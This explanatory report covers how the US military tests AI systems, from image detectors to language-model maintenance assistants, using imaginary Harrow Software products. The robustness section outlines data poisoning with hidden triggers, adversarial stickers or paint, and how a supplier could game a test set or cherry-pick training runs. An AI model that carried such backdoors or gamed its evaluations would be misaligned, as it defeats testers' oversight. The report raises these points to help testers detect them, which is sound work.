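The dataset may contain synthetic examples, such as computer-generated cracks, which are useful for rare faults. But if Harrow trained the model with the same image generator, the tool may detect synthetic cracks by the generator's style and still miss real ones. The test plan must therefore identify which data are real and which are synthetic.

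Testers also need a way to judge whether the dataset is good enough. The manual suggests measuring how much it differs from the training data and how closely it matches the operational environment. According to the manual, the dataset should grow over time.

### Who does the work

Besides securing testers' access to the training data, the programme manager works with the test organisations to appoint a "trusted agent", who helps develop and maintain the test datasets. The manual does not specify who this should be. A government laboratory could do the job, but Harrow could not, because it is the developer.

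The integrated test team must include people who understand AI models and their data. The team helps choose the metrics, works out how much computing power the tests need, and contributes to the request for proposals. The operational test agency works with the trusted agent to pick independent test data and keep that data from the developer.

An outside check on all this is fairly unlikely, because the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees only selected programmes. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the director's office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track buying route. By February 2026, the office's oversight list included 15 of the route's roughly 110 active efforts.

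The office also lost nearly 100 civilian posts to cuts by Defense Secretary Hegseth in 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

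Specialist advice on AI may be just as scarce. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. The department reported 378 uses of AI that month, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. A small programme should therefore expect to write most of its own test plan, and should make sure that someone on its team can.

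### What the test strategy must contain

The manual lists the contents of the test strategy, the document in which the programme manager and the testers agree on the scope of testing. Besides the risk assessments, metrics and ethical principles, it must include:

- **Data cards**, which describe how the developer collected, processed and protected each dataset. For the crack detector, the card should state who labelled the photographs and whether anyone checked the labels with dye.
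- **Model cards.** If the tool uses one model to find the suspension arm and another to find the crack, the strategy has to consider both and their combined result.
- **A process for building and maintaining the test and independent test datasets.**
- **A plan for evaluating human-machine teaming**, meaning how well people and the system work together.
- **A plan for modelling and simulation**, including of conditions too rare or dangerous to test directly.
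- **A plan for evaluating safety**, which covers the AI's critical functions.
- **A list of measures to evaluate again after fielding**, for example when the army adopts a new camera.
- **A monitoring plan**, to identify changes in the system or its surroundings that may call for more testing.

The teaming plan needs particular attention because a good model can make a team worse. The manual's questions include whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions, and whether they notice and respond when it behaves unexpectedly. Testers could have some mechanics inspect arms with the tool and others inspect the same arms without it, and include a few cracked arms that they know the tool misses. If the mechanics with the tool overlook those arms more often than the others do, they are trusting it too much.

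The more detailed plan for each operational test must also explain when and how often the developer trains the model, and whether any training happens during the test. If Harrow retrained the detector on the Wednesday of a five-day trial, the results would come from two different models.

### Contract terms that make testing possible

The manual directs test organisations to work with the programme manager on contract terms that give testers enough detail to evaluate the developer's reported results.

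| Access to | What testers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Training and validation datasets | Look for overlap with the independent dataset, and see which conditions are missing |
| Architecture (the model's design) and trained parameters (its weights) | Run the model themselves and investigate its failures |
| Training settings, such as the number of passes through the data | Repeat the training and compare the results |
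| The developer's computing environment and version records | Confirm which version produced a reported score |
| Safety and assurance documents | Learn which failures the developer already knows about |
| Interface documents and software emulations | Try the tool with simulated army systems before a live test |

Repeating the training may not reproduce Harrow's model exactly, because training involves chance. The manual warns that the same data can produce different models in different runs. A small difference in scores is therefore not evidence of dishonesty, but a large one needs an explanation.

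CNAS recommends another term, which would require suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI techniques that pose new testing problems. This would help testers avoid what CNAS calls "hidden AI". An AI bill of materials could provide much of this information if the supplier delivers it before the testers finish their plan.

If Harrow regards its photographs as trade secrets, the contract could let testers examine them on Harrow's premises, or let the trusted agent make the comparison and report only the number of overlaps. The term should cover the photographs Harrow used for fine-tuning and require Harrow to state what it knows about the original model's data.

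If the army leaves these terms until after the award, it has to negotiate with a supplier that no longer faces competitors. Harrow could charge heavily for the photographs, or discover that its own licence forbids sharing them. Testers could still learn a good deal about how well the tool works by running it on new photographs they take themselves, but without Harrow's photographs they would have more trouble explaining a failure or checking older test photographs for overlap.

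The consequences can last well beyond the first test. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) warn that a programme could obtain enough rights to field a first version and still lack the dataset records it needs to maintain performance. Retraining might then be infeasible. When the army bought a new type of truck, it would have to go back to Harrow on Harrow's terms or start again with another supplier.

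### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testers might run the detector on the shared test dataset, discover that it confuses scratches with cracks, and test it again after Harrow retrains it. CNAS recommends placing operators with developers at this stage, when design changes are cheaper. A mechanic could quickly point out, for example, that nobody photographs a suspension arm from the angle used in Harrow's pictures.

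*Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Pentagon's research and engineering office (USD(R&E)), acknowledges that the tools and methods needed for this work are "still emerging" and that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI systems.

Under the parent instruction, operational testers must evaluate the version that soldiers will receive, or one that represents it, with trained operators in realistic conditions, including relevant extremes. For the crack detector, this means testing it with ordinary mechanics on muddy trucks while a convoy waits to leave.

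Operational testers should reuse earlier results, including the supplier's, where they can. The instruction requires a formal process for deciding which data are good enough. It also requires testers to review accepted data if later hardware or software changes might have affected them. Retraining the detector would call for such a review.

### Testing under the software acquisition pathway

Programmes traditionally develop a product, test it and then field it. The software acquisition pathway, which the department now requires for software-intensive programmes, replaces this sequence with a planning phase followed by repeated short cycles of development and delivery. Programmes write their test strategy during the planning phase. They then deliver a first usable version and keep improving it using automated tests and users' comments.

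Faster releases leave less time for both kinds of testing. Suppose Harrow releases a new model every two weeks, and a field trial takes six weeks to arrange and run. By the end of the trial, the tested model is three releases old. Developmental testers may have only a few days to find a fault before the next version arrives.

The manual requires operational testing to keep pace with the model's development, and tells testers to automate as much as possible. The army could run every release against the independent dataset and save field trials for changes that raise the risk. But if Harrow learns its score every two weeks, it can gradually adjust the model to suit the test photographs, even without seeing them. Testers can slow this by telling Harrow only whether each release passed, and by regularly adding new photographs.

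Lugo and Davis examined whether the pathway gives programme offices enough guidance for AI. They followed an imaginary AI targeting system through the planning phase, along with a conventional flight-planning program for comparison. They then rated the guidance in five areas as explicit, partial or absent. It was generally adequate for the flight planner but uneven for the targeting system:

| Area | Rating for the AI system | Main weakness |
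|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | Much of the detail on AI is in supplementary guidance |
| Data and data rights | Partial | No minimum standard for records of origin, labelling quality or versions |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data, weights and settings |
| Management after fielding | Partial | No clear triggers for retraining or renewed approval |
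| Human oversight | Partial | No dedicated planning document or review |

The "explicit" rating for testing depends on guidance from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. A programme office unaware of this guidance could easily plan a test suited to ordinary software, in which the same input always gives the same output. Lugo and Davis recommend a separate branch of the pathway for AI, with a required annex on training and evaluation data.

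Their ratings are informed judgements rather than measurements. One of the two researchers, who has worked in defence acquisition, assigned all of them, and neither system was a real programme. Their table of governing documents omits DoDM 5000.101 and its parent instruction, although both had been in force for nearly a year when they compiled it. The manual covers some of what they found missing, including data cards, monitoring plans and criteria for retesting after fielding, so the ratings for data and post-fielding management may be too harsh.

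The omission still supports their wider complaint that the guidance is scattered across too many documents. They missed the manual despite searching the department's collections of acquisition policy. A busy programme office could miss it just as easily, particularly if it starts from the pathway's instruction, which dates from 2020.

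## Testing a model built for one task

Once the army has a test plan and a set of photographs that the supplier has never seen, testers can start on the model. The crack detector is a fairly easy case because cracked parts turn up often in a workshop. Many military image models are built to detect something much rarer. Suppose Harrow Software also sells the army a model that flags vehicles in photographs from a surveillance drone. Nearly all the photographs show empty fields and roads, and the analysts want the model to pick out the few that contain vehicles.

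Testers normally examine the model alone, then the model with the drone's camera, processor and display, and finally the complete system with analysts using it. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing follows roughly this order, and two of the department's non-binding guidebooks on developmental testing add much of the practical detail. The first, published in February 2025, covers AI-enabled systems. The second, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), followed in September and covers machines that act physically without continuous human control. It excludes decision aids for people, so it applies to Harrow's model if the detections steer the drone but not if they only appear on an analyst's screen, though its methods are useful in both cases.

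### Accuracy, precision and recall

The testers run the model on 10,000 photographs, 100 of which show a vehicle. The model flags 95 of those 100. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 without a vehicle, a false alarm rate of 2%.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in the photograph | 95 true positives (TP) | 5 false negatives (FN) | 100 |
| No vehicle | 198 false positives (FP) | 9,702 true negatives (TN) | 9,900 |
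| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Testers calculate the standard measures from these counts:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 9,797 / 10,000 = 98% |
| Recall, the share of vehicles that the model finds | TP / (TP + FN) | 95 / 100 = 95% |
| False-alarm rate, the share of empty photographs that it flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 198 / 9,900 = 2% |
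| Precision, the share of alarms that are correct | TP / (TP + FP) | 95 / 293 = 32% |

The model is 98% accurate, but only about one in three of the photographs it flags contains a vehicle. There are 99 empty photographs for every one with a vehicle, so a 2% false-alarm rate produces about two false alarms for every correct flag.

Accuracy is an especially poor guide when the target is rare. A program that never raised an alarm would be right about all 9,900 empty photographs and score 99%, higher than Harrow's model, without finding a single vehicle. The Department of Defense makes the same point with an imaginary terrorism model that always predicts no attack and is almost perfectly accurate.

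Precision also depends on the share of photographs that show a vehicle. If Harrow tested the same model on 10,000 photographs and half of them showed vehicles, the model would raise 4,750 correct alarms and 100 false ones. Harrow could then truthfully advertise a precision of 98%. The army should therefore ask what share of the test photographs showed a vehicle. If it also has the recall and the false-alarm rate, it can work out the precision to expect from its own drones, as long as its photographs are about as difficult as Harrow's.

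The testers also need to decide whether to count photographs or vehicles. If a photograph shows three trucks and the model marks one, it has flagged the right photograph but missed two vehicles. Harrow and the army could report quite different recall from the same test unless they agree on this beforehand.

### Choosing which mistakes to accept

Models of this kind usually give each photograph a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold finds more vehicles and causes more false alarms. Harrow's model might perform like this on the 10,000 photographs:

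| Threshold | Vehicles found | False alarms | Precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 990 | 9% | 0.17 |
| Medium | 95 | 198 | 32% | 0.48 |
| High | 80 | 20 | 80% | 0.80 |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. It lets a commander see every available trade-off between the two, instead of only the one the supplier chose.

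The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). The high threshold scores much better on F1 here, although it misses 20 vehicles. A unit that sends a patrol to every detection might also prefer that threshold, but a unit guarding a base against truck bombs might rather check 990 false alarms than miss that many vehicles. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which the Department of Defense notes is wrong for most real missions.

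A badly chosen measure can also distort the model during development. The guidebook gives the example of a chemical-agent detector whose maker earns more for a high probability of detection. Training would then penalise missed attacks heavily, and false alarms might increase until soldiers could no longer use the device. Testers should therefore ask which measure Harrow's engineers used to train the model.

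### How many photographs are enough

A model that finds 95 out of 100 vehicles in a test could have a true recall of only about 90% and have done better on that sample by chance.

One simple way to set a pass mark is to show the model a certain number of vehicles and allow no misses. Suppose that p is the model's chance of detecting the vehicle in any one photograph. Its chance of detecting n vehicles in a row is p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. The testers want a model that falls short of the requirement to have no more than a 5% chance of passing, so they need pⁿ to be 0.05 or less. Solving for n gives:

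n = ln(0.05) / ln(p), rounded up

| Recall to be shown | Result of the formula | Photographs with a vehicle, no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 58.4 | 59 |
| 99% | 298.1 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,994.2 | 2,995 |

If the model finds the vehicle in all 59 photographs, the testers can state with 95% confidence that its recall is at least 95%. This means that a model with a recall below 95% would fail the test at least 95 times in 100. Cutting the tolerable failure rate by a factor of ten requires about ten times as many photographs, so very high reliability is expensive to demonstrate.

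All 59 photographs have to show a vehicle. If only 1% of drone photographs do, the testers will have to collect about 5,900.

Good models also often fail this test. A model with a true recall of 98% has only a 30% chance of finding all 59 vehicles. The testers could instead allow one miss in 93 photographs, which gives the same confidence that recall is at least 95% and makes a good model more likely to pass. But they have to choose the rule before they start. If they begin with 59, see a miss and then add photographs until the model passes, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

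### Why operational data break the formula

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that the testers drew them from the conditions in which soldiers will use the model. Military test data often break both assumptions.

Drones take pictures in rapid succession, so 59 photographs may show the same truck on the same road within a minute. If the model finds the truck in one photograph, it will probably find it in all of them. Photographs from six flights over the same range may provide little more evidence than six independent trials. Testers should spread the photographs over different vehicles, places and days, and count flights or vehicles as well as photographs.

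Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to analyse drone video with AI, ran into the second problem. Jack Shanahan, the general who led it, said the model still worked when the team deployed it, but the location differed from the training videos. His examples, according to UAS Vision, were more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals. The team found it important to refine the model in the first five days of a deployment.

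An enemy can deliberately break the assumption that test photographs represent what the model will see in use. Once enemy soldiers learn that drones are looking for trucks, they start hiding their trucks, and last month's photographs no longer represent the vehicles the army needs to find. Testing on more of those photographs does not correct for this.

### Covering combinations of conditions

A model may work over forest by day and over other ground at night but fail over forest at night. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since three kinds of light, three kinds of ground, three states of the air and three heights already make 81.

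Combinatorial testing, one of the methods that the Department of Defense lists in its manual, reduces the number by covering every pair of conditions at least once. Nine flights are enough here:

| Flight | Light | Ground | Air | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Desert | Clear | 500 m |
| 2 | Day | Forest | Rain | 1,500 m |
| 3 | Day | Town | Haze | 3,000 m |
| 4 | Dusk | Desert | Rain | 3,000 m |
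| 5 | Dusk | Forest | Haze | 500 m |
| 6 | Dusk | Town | Clear | 1,500 m |
| 7 | Night | Desert | Haze | 1,500 m |
| 8 | Night | Forest | Clear | 3,000 m |
| 9 | Night | Town | Rain | 500 m |

Any two conditions from different columns, such as dusk and rain, appear together in exactly one flight. A weakness that appears only when three conditions occur together can still go undetected, because some combinations, such as forest at night in the rain, are not flown. Testing every combination of three conditions would take 27 flights.

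Testers would learn very little from one photograph per flight. To show 95% recall in each row, they would need 59 vehicles per flight, or 531 altogether, and the model would have to detect every one. Even a model with 98% recall would almost certainly miss at least one of the 531. It makes more sense to use smaller samples to find the weak rows and keep the strict test for the conditions that matter most to the mission.

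The Department of Defense is cautious about such designs for machine learning. The designs let testers estimate performance between the tested points by assuming that it changes smoothly. An aircraft's performance mostly does, and engineers know where the exceptions are, such as near the speed of sound. No theory predicts where the exceptions will be for an image model. Harrow's model might find trucks at 500 and 1,500 metres but miss them at 900, perhaps because of how it shrinks pictures of a certain size. The department therefore advises testers to assess average and worst-case performance separately, often by different methods.

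To find the worst cases, testers can use a search in which each result determines the next test. If the model's score for a truck falls when the shadows get longer, the next tests use still longer shadows, then add haze, until the model misses the truck. This finds failures efficiently, but the failure rate is not the one analysts would see, because the tests are chosen to make the model fail. Testers should report it separately from the recall on representative photographs.

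### Small changes and deliberate deception

Engineers call a model "robust" if small changes in the input don't change its answer much, or if its worst performance is still acceptable. To measure the first kind of robustness, testers can take 1,000 photographs, darken each one slightly or shift it by a few pixels, and count how many answers change. A person would hardly notice the edits, so many changed answers suggest that the model is too fragile for real cameras.

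An enemy can exploit this fragility. In 2018 American researchers showed that a few black and white stickers could make an image model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The equivalent for Harrow's model might be a pattern painted on the roof of a truck. Testers should try methods that an enemy could plausibly use, including paint, nets, decoys and branches. Digitally changing individual pixels is useful for finding weaknesses, but an enemy would need access to the drone's video to do it. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its autonomy guidebook that adversarial tests depend on assumptions about the enemy that may be wrong. Testers should record those assumptions so intelligence staff can correct them.

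Data poisoning is harder to test for, because the model may misbehave only when a particular trigger appears, such as the vehicle number in the maintenance assistant. If the trigger were a yellow square on a truck's roof, ordinary test photographs would not contain it, so recall, precision and every other score would look normal.

Testers have a better chance if they have access to the training data. They can check a random sample of labels against the photographs, compare the error rates of different data suppliers, and look for small groups of similar photographs with surprising labels. If one source looks suspicious, Harrow can retrain the model without it, and the testers can compare the two versions. A careful attacker could still escape notice, particularly if the attack uses only a few hundred photographs among millions.

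Data that nobody has tampered with can cause a similar fault. Engineers call one version "giraffing", after models that report giraffes in pictures that contain none, because giraffes were too common in the training data. If every car park in Harrow's training data was full, the model may have learned to associate painted parking bays with vehicles. Testers can check for this with photographs of empty car parks.

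### Training the model more than once

To find out how much chance in training affects the detector, Harrow could train it five times and let the testers score each version on the same photographs. Suppose the recall figures are 95%, 94%, 96%, 95% and 83%. The average is about 93%, but a buyer would get either one of the four good versions or the poor one.

The army will use only one of these files, and that file's test results are the best evidence about it. The other runs help the army judge how far it can trust Harrow's training process. When results vary this much between runs, a good result for today's model is weak evidence about the next one Harrow trains, even if Harrow changes nothing else. If the results varied less, the army could trust the process more.

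Repeated training also lets a supplier make its model look better than it is. If Harrow trains 50 versions and picks the one with the best score, part of that score is probably luck. The army should ask how many versions Harrow tried and take the final score from photographs that weren't used to choose among them.

### Rechecking the model on smaller hardware

Harrow probably developed the model on powerful processors, but a small drone has limited electricity and cooling. To make the model fit, engineers may store its weights less precisely or remove parts that seem to contribute little. They may also convert the file for a different type of chip. The Department of Defense requires operational testers to consider the effects of this compression and conversion.

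The overall score may hide these effects. Suppose the original model and the compressed one each find 95 of 100 vehicles, but miss a different five. Their recall is identical, but they disagree on ten vehicles. If the compressed model's five misses are all small, distant trucks, the army has lost an important capability. The testers should run both versions on the same photographs and examine every disagreement. This is a kind of differential testing, which compares the outputs of two programs given the same input.

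They also need to run the compressed model on the drone's own processor for as long as a real mission lasts. Many chips slow down when they get hot. A model that processes every photograph in the first ten minutes may skip half of them after an hour, and a test on stored photographs in an air-conditioned laboratory wouldn't show this. The Department of Defense recommends testing the software on its intended computing hardware with a real-time simulation, to check that answers arrive soon enough to be useful.

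### The model inside its system

A system can fail even when its model detects an object correctly. The model may find a truck while the navigation software places it 200 metres from its true position, or the radio link may drop the photograph before an analyst sees it. System tests therefore need to measure the whole chain, for example by the share of vehicles that appear at the right place on the analyst's map within 30 seconds.

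Complete tests with real drones are slow and expensive, so the Department of Defense recommends starting small and alternating between two kinds of test. Testers first run very large batches of cheap trials, often in simulation, on one component such as the detector and its camera. The results show where the component nearly always succeeds, where it nearly always fails, and where its performance changes. Testers then run most of their realistic trials where the outcome is uncertain, because they learn little from flying where the result is obvious.

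For Harrow's model, 100,000 simulated photographs might show that detection becomes unreliable when a truck is less than 20 pixels long. The testers would then fly at heights where trucks appear about that size. If the model starts to fail at 35 pixels in flight, the simulation is missing something, perhaps the blur from the drone's vibration. The testers add blur, repeat the large batch, and check that the simulated results match the flights before adding the next component.

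Some suppliers won't let the government test the model separately, so the army can learn about it only by testing the whole system. In that case, the Department of Defense advises looking specifically for the faults that machine learning is prone to, including sensitivity to small changes and poor worst-case performance. Faults are also harder to diagnose this way, because testers may be unable to tell whether the model or the camera caused a miss.

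A system can also guard against a model's bad answers through runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks whether the model is working in familiar conditions. If it isn't, the monitor switches the system to a simpler, more dependable method. Harrow's monitor might identify a snowstorm, stop showing detections and send the photographs straight to an analyst. Testers must check that the monitor detects unfamiliar conditions in time, that the switch works properly, and that the analyst can handle the sudden extra work.

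Some hazards come from the way the parts interact, even when each part does what its designers intended. System-theoretic process analysis is a method for finding them before a test. A team draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, then asks what would happen if a command were missing, unnecessary, badly timed, or applied for too long or too briefly. The autonomy guidebook describes its use on an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. Although the aircraft had already passed the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews, the team found another 50 safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. Some of the handovers between the human and the software were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre for returning control safely to the human might have been unsafe. An army could find similar problems in a drone that turns towards each vehicle its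 model detects.

### How much work the alarms create

Once the system is in use, false alarms take up analysts' time. If the drone takes one photograph a second and 1% of the photographs show a vehicle, as in the first test, the model would raise about 34 correct alarms and 71 false ones an hour.

*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) gives a rough idea of how this affects people. The researchers gave participants two-minute rounds with different numbers of objects to classify, and measured how often they flagged the right and wrong ones. The results roughly matched a simple model in which a person needs 12 seconds per task, and so has time for about ten in a round.

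If an analyst also needed 12 seconds for each alarm, one drone would take up 21 minutes of every hour. Four drones would create 84 minutes of checking per hour, more than one analyst could do. The analyst would have to skip some alarms or only glance at them, and the team's recall would fall even though the model's recall stayed the same. The 12-second figure comes from a different task, so the testers should time their own analysts, including in busy periods. The Department of Defense wants them to measure both normal workload and unusual peaks.

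Testers also ask analysts how tired or frustrated they are. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) states that surveys are often the only way to evaluate this, and calls for proper scientific design. A question such as "Did the AI reduce your workload?" encourages analysts to say yes. It is better to ask them to rate their workload after each session, with and without the model, and to compare the ratings with their speed and mistakes.

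### Predicting failures and misplaced trust

An analyst who knows when the model tends to fail can look more carefully in those conditions. To test whether analysts know this, the army can show trained analysts 50 new photographs and ask them to predict whether the model will find the vehicle in each. If they predict its failures no better than chance, their training or the display needs work. The Department of Defense also advises testing with typical users instead of engineers, contractors or specially chosen "golden" crews, who are likely to know the system better than most users.

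Analysts who misplace their trust in a model may accept a false alarm because the model raised it, or stop examining photographs that it didn't flag. Researchers call this automation bias. A very good model can make the problem worse, because people who seldom see a mistake tend to stop looking for one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more such errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

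People can also reject good advice from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

They measured both tendencies in their own experiment. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point identified a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in an earlier study. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated, meaning they were better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice.

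This is encouraging but limited evidence about soldiers using a real system. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, which typically took 12 minutes, and nobody's life depended on the answers. Kahn and colleagues think military training probably helped, but accept that their study cannot prove it.

The design is easy to adapt for Harrow's model. Analysts judge each photograph without the model's help, then see its answer and decide again. The testers include some photographs that the model gets wrong. They count how often analysts abandon a correct answer to agree with the model, and how often they keep a wrong answer when the model is right. If analysts often abandon correct answers, the display may need to show the model's uncertainty more clearly. If they often keep wrong ones, they may need more practice with the system before they rely on it.

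### Two American trials

Project Maven first tested an image model in an operational setting in December 2017, after six months of development. The team took the model to the Middle East and ran it on video from ScanEagle drones. A week into the trial, it was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. An accuracy figure doesn't show whether the errors were missed vehicles or false alarms. An analyst would need to know, because they can dismiss a false alarm but may never find out about a missed vehicle.

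In later tests with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven reportedly identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. Yet Kahn and colleagues report that the corps used the complete system with only 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. The comparison involves different wars and equipment, so it isn't a controlled test, but it suggests that a model can be worse than a person at recognising objects and still make the team much faster, provided that people have time to catch its mistakes.

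In DASH 2, a two-week experiment near the end of summer 2025, the US Air Force compared people and machines more directly. The software suggested courses of action for air battles instead of finding objects in images, but the Air Force tested it with operators in simulated battle conditions, as an army should test Harrow's system. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that the machines produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and 30 times as many options as teams without AI. ExecutiveGov adds that software from two of the Air Force's partners generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems within an hour, with accuracy similar to people's.

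Thousands of options are useful only if somebody can tell which ones are sound. ExecutiveGov reports that 70% of the recommendations were valid in one case. The Air Force said that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to 90%, but that is a prediction until testers run the corrected version. Human performance specialists also collected data on the operators' workload and teamwork, and the Department of War concluded that AI can speed up decisions while keeping people at the centre. A buyer would want to know how many of the invalid recommendations the operators noticed, and how many they would have carried out.

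Realistic conditions for such tests are hard to arrange. In August 2023 the Pentagon's testing office reported that no national test range was ready to test complete AI or autonomous systems realistically, and it turned to portable test kits (DiNardo, 2024, *Testing office moving toward portable testing kits for AI and autonomous systems*). The problem extends beyond AI. In fiscal 2025 DOT&E judged the testing fully adequate in only 16 of 26 evaluations of military systems. Its reasons included testing versions different from those soldiers would receive, and ranges that could not reproduce operational conditions. If the army cannot fly Harrow's drone over a snow-covered forest, the test report should list that as an untested condition, so that a commander in Norway doesn't rely on a recall figure measured in Texas.

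## Testing general-purpose language models and agents

When a model looks for vehicles in drone photographs, testers can mark its answers right or wrong because each photograph either shows a vehicle or doesn't. A maintenance assistant that writes paragraphs is harder to grade, since two good mechanics could disagree about whether a paragraph is acceptable. The Department of Defense's operational testing manual, DoDM 5000.101, excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards) until test procedures mature.

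The exclusion appears to stand, but it applies only to this manual. The general instruction on operational testing still applies, so a programme office that buys a language model must test it, but with much less guidance than it would have for a crack detector. Congress has ordered a common framework for assessing models, which is not due until June 2027.

### Millions of users and no test manual

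The department put language models into wide use anyway. In December 2025 it announced GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give commercial models to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini came first, and ChatGPT and Grok followed on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). All three have clearance at Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. That clearance concerns the security of the cloud environment that holds the data, so a cleared model could still give false answers, such as citing a regulation that doesn't exist.

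Language models are also moving onto classified networks. Vincent reports that in May 2026 the department announced agreements for this with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

Public evidence of how well the models do military work consists mostly of anecdotes, which cannot replace tests. In September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that people using the Maven targeting and analysis software liked the newer ChatGPT better than Anthropic's model, and found Grok much faster than either. Michael was defending the removal of Anthropic's products at the time, and users can like a fluent answer that is wrong. By contrast, an anonymous official told Vincent that with Claude at home they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil offered no way to build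 agents. The platform's task force had been teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July, so access may differ between units.

### Why the methods for single-task models fall short

The drone model has only two possible answers for each photograph, but the maintenance assistant could state the correct torque for a bolt in hundreds of ways. A program that compares its text with a reference answer would therefore reject many good replies. It might also accept a reply that states the torque correctly but leaves out the instruction to disconnect the battery first.

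General-purpose models also have no fixed use. People use the same model on GenAI.mil to fill in travel forms and to draft policy, and a test on travel forms provides little evidence of how well the model drafts policy. Testers can draw a representative sample of questions for a particular use, but it is hard to imagine a representative sample of everything 3 million people might type.

The same question can produce different answers, because language models usually generate text partly at random. Suppose the assistant answers a question about a radio correctly 90% of the time. If ten mechanics ask it, the chance that all ten get a correct answer is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, but a tester who asked only once would probably record a pass. The wording of a question can also change the answer. The assistant may find the right page for "transmitter inoperative" and the wrong one for "radio won't key".

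Testers of the crack detector could compare its training photographs with their own. But developers of language models seldom disclose their training data, so the army can't easily tell which topics the data barely covers or whether it includes the test questions. Published test questions and many old army manuals spread across the internet, so a model's training data may include either.

To check whether an assistant uses the manuals it is given, testers make a separate copy of the document store and change a torque setting in it from 45 newton metres to 47. If the assistant still answers 45, it is probably relying on what the model memorised in training instead of the manual. That would be dangerous the next time the army corrected a manual. Testers should delete the altered copy when they finish, because the wrong setting in it is also dangerous.

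### Building questions from the user's own work

NIST, the US standards institute, is drafting general advice on such tests. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft NIST released for comment in August, describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. It covers language models and agents as well as older kinds of AI. ExecutiveGov notes another NIST draft, on automated benchmarks for language models. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring method. These drafts can help an army organise a test, but the army still has to write the questions.

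For the maintenance assistant, testers could start with questions that mechanics really asked, including the slang and spelling mistakes. Experienced mechanics would write down what a good answer must contain and which page supports it. The set should also include questions that the assistant ought not to answer directly:

| Type of question | Example | Acceptable response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fault | A radio powers up but will not transmit | The correct steps, with the page |
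| Missing detail | The mechanic doesn't name the vehicle | A request for the vehicle type |
| Outside the manuals | A fault in a borrowed foreign truck | A clear statement that the manuals don't cover it |
| Conflicting pages | Two editions give different torque settings | The current setting, with a note about the conflict |
| False assumption | "Why is this bolt set to 60?" when the manual gives 45 | A correction |
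| Unsafe shortcut | How to run the engine with a safety switch bypassed | A refusal, and the approved procedure |

Without the last five rows, an assistant that confidently answers everything would have an advantage over one that knows when to stop.

Testers can word the question about each fault in three ways and ask each version three times. With 100 faults, that gives 900 answers, but the effective sample size is still closer to 100 than to 900 because answers about the same fault tend to fail together. A strict rule would count a fault as passed only if all nine answers were acceptable.

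They should also record which page the search retrieved. Suppose they ask 400 questions and the search finds the right page for 360. The model answers 342 of those correctly and fails on the other 40. The overall score is 85.5%, and the search caused 40 of the 58 failures. A better language model could correct at most 18, so Harrow would do better to work on the search.

### Grading answers, and checking the graders

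People have to judge most of these answers, and the score means little if the judges disagree. Suppose two mechanics separately grade the same 200 answers:

| | Second mechanic: acceptable | Second mechanic: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| First mechanic: acceptable | 160 | 14 |
| First mechanic: unacceptable | 14 | 12 |

They agree on 172 answers, or 86%. But each of them accepts 87% of the answers, so they would often agree even if they graded at random. The chance that both would accept an answer is 0.87 × 0.87, and the chance that both would reject it is 0.13 × 0.13, which add up to about 77%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

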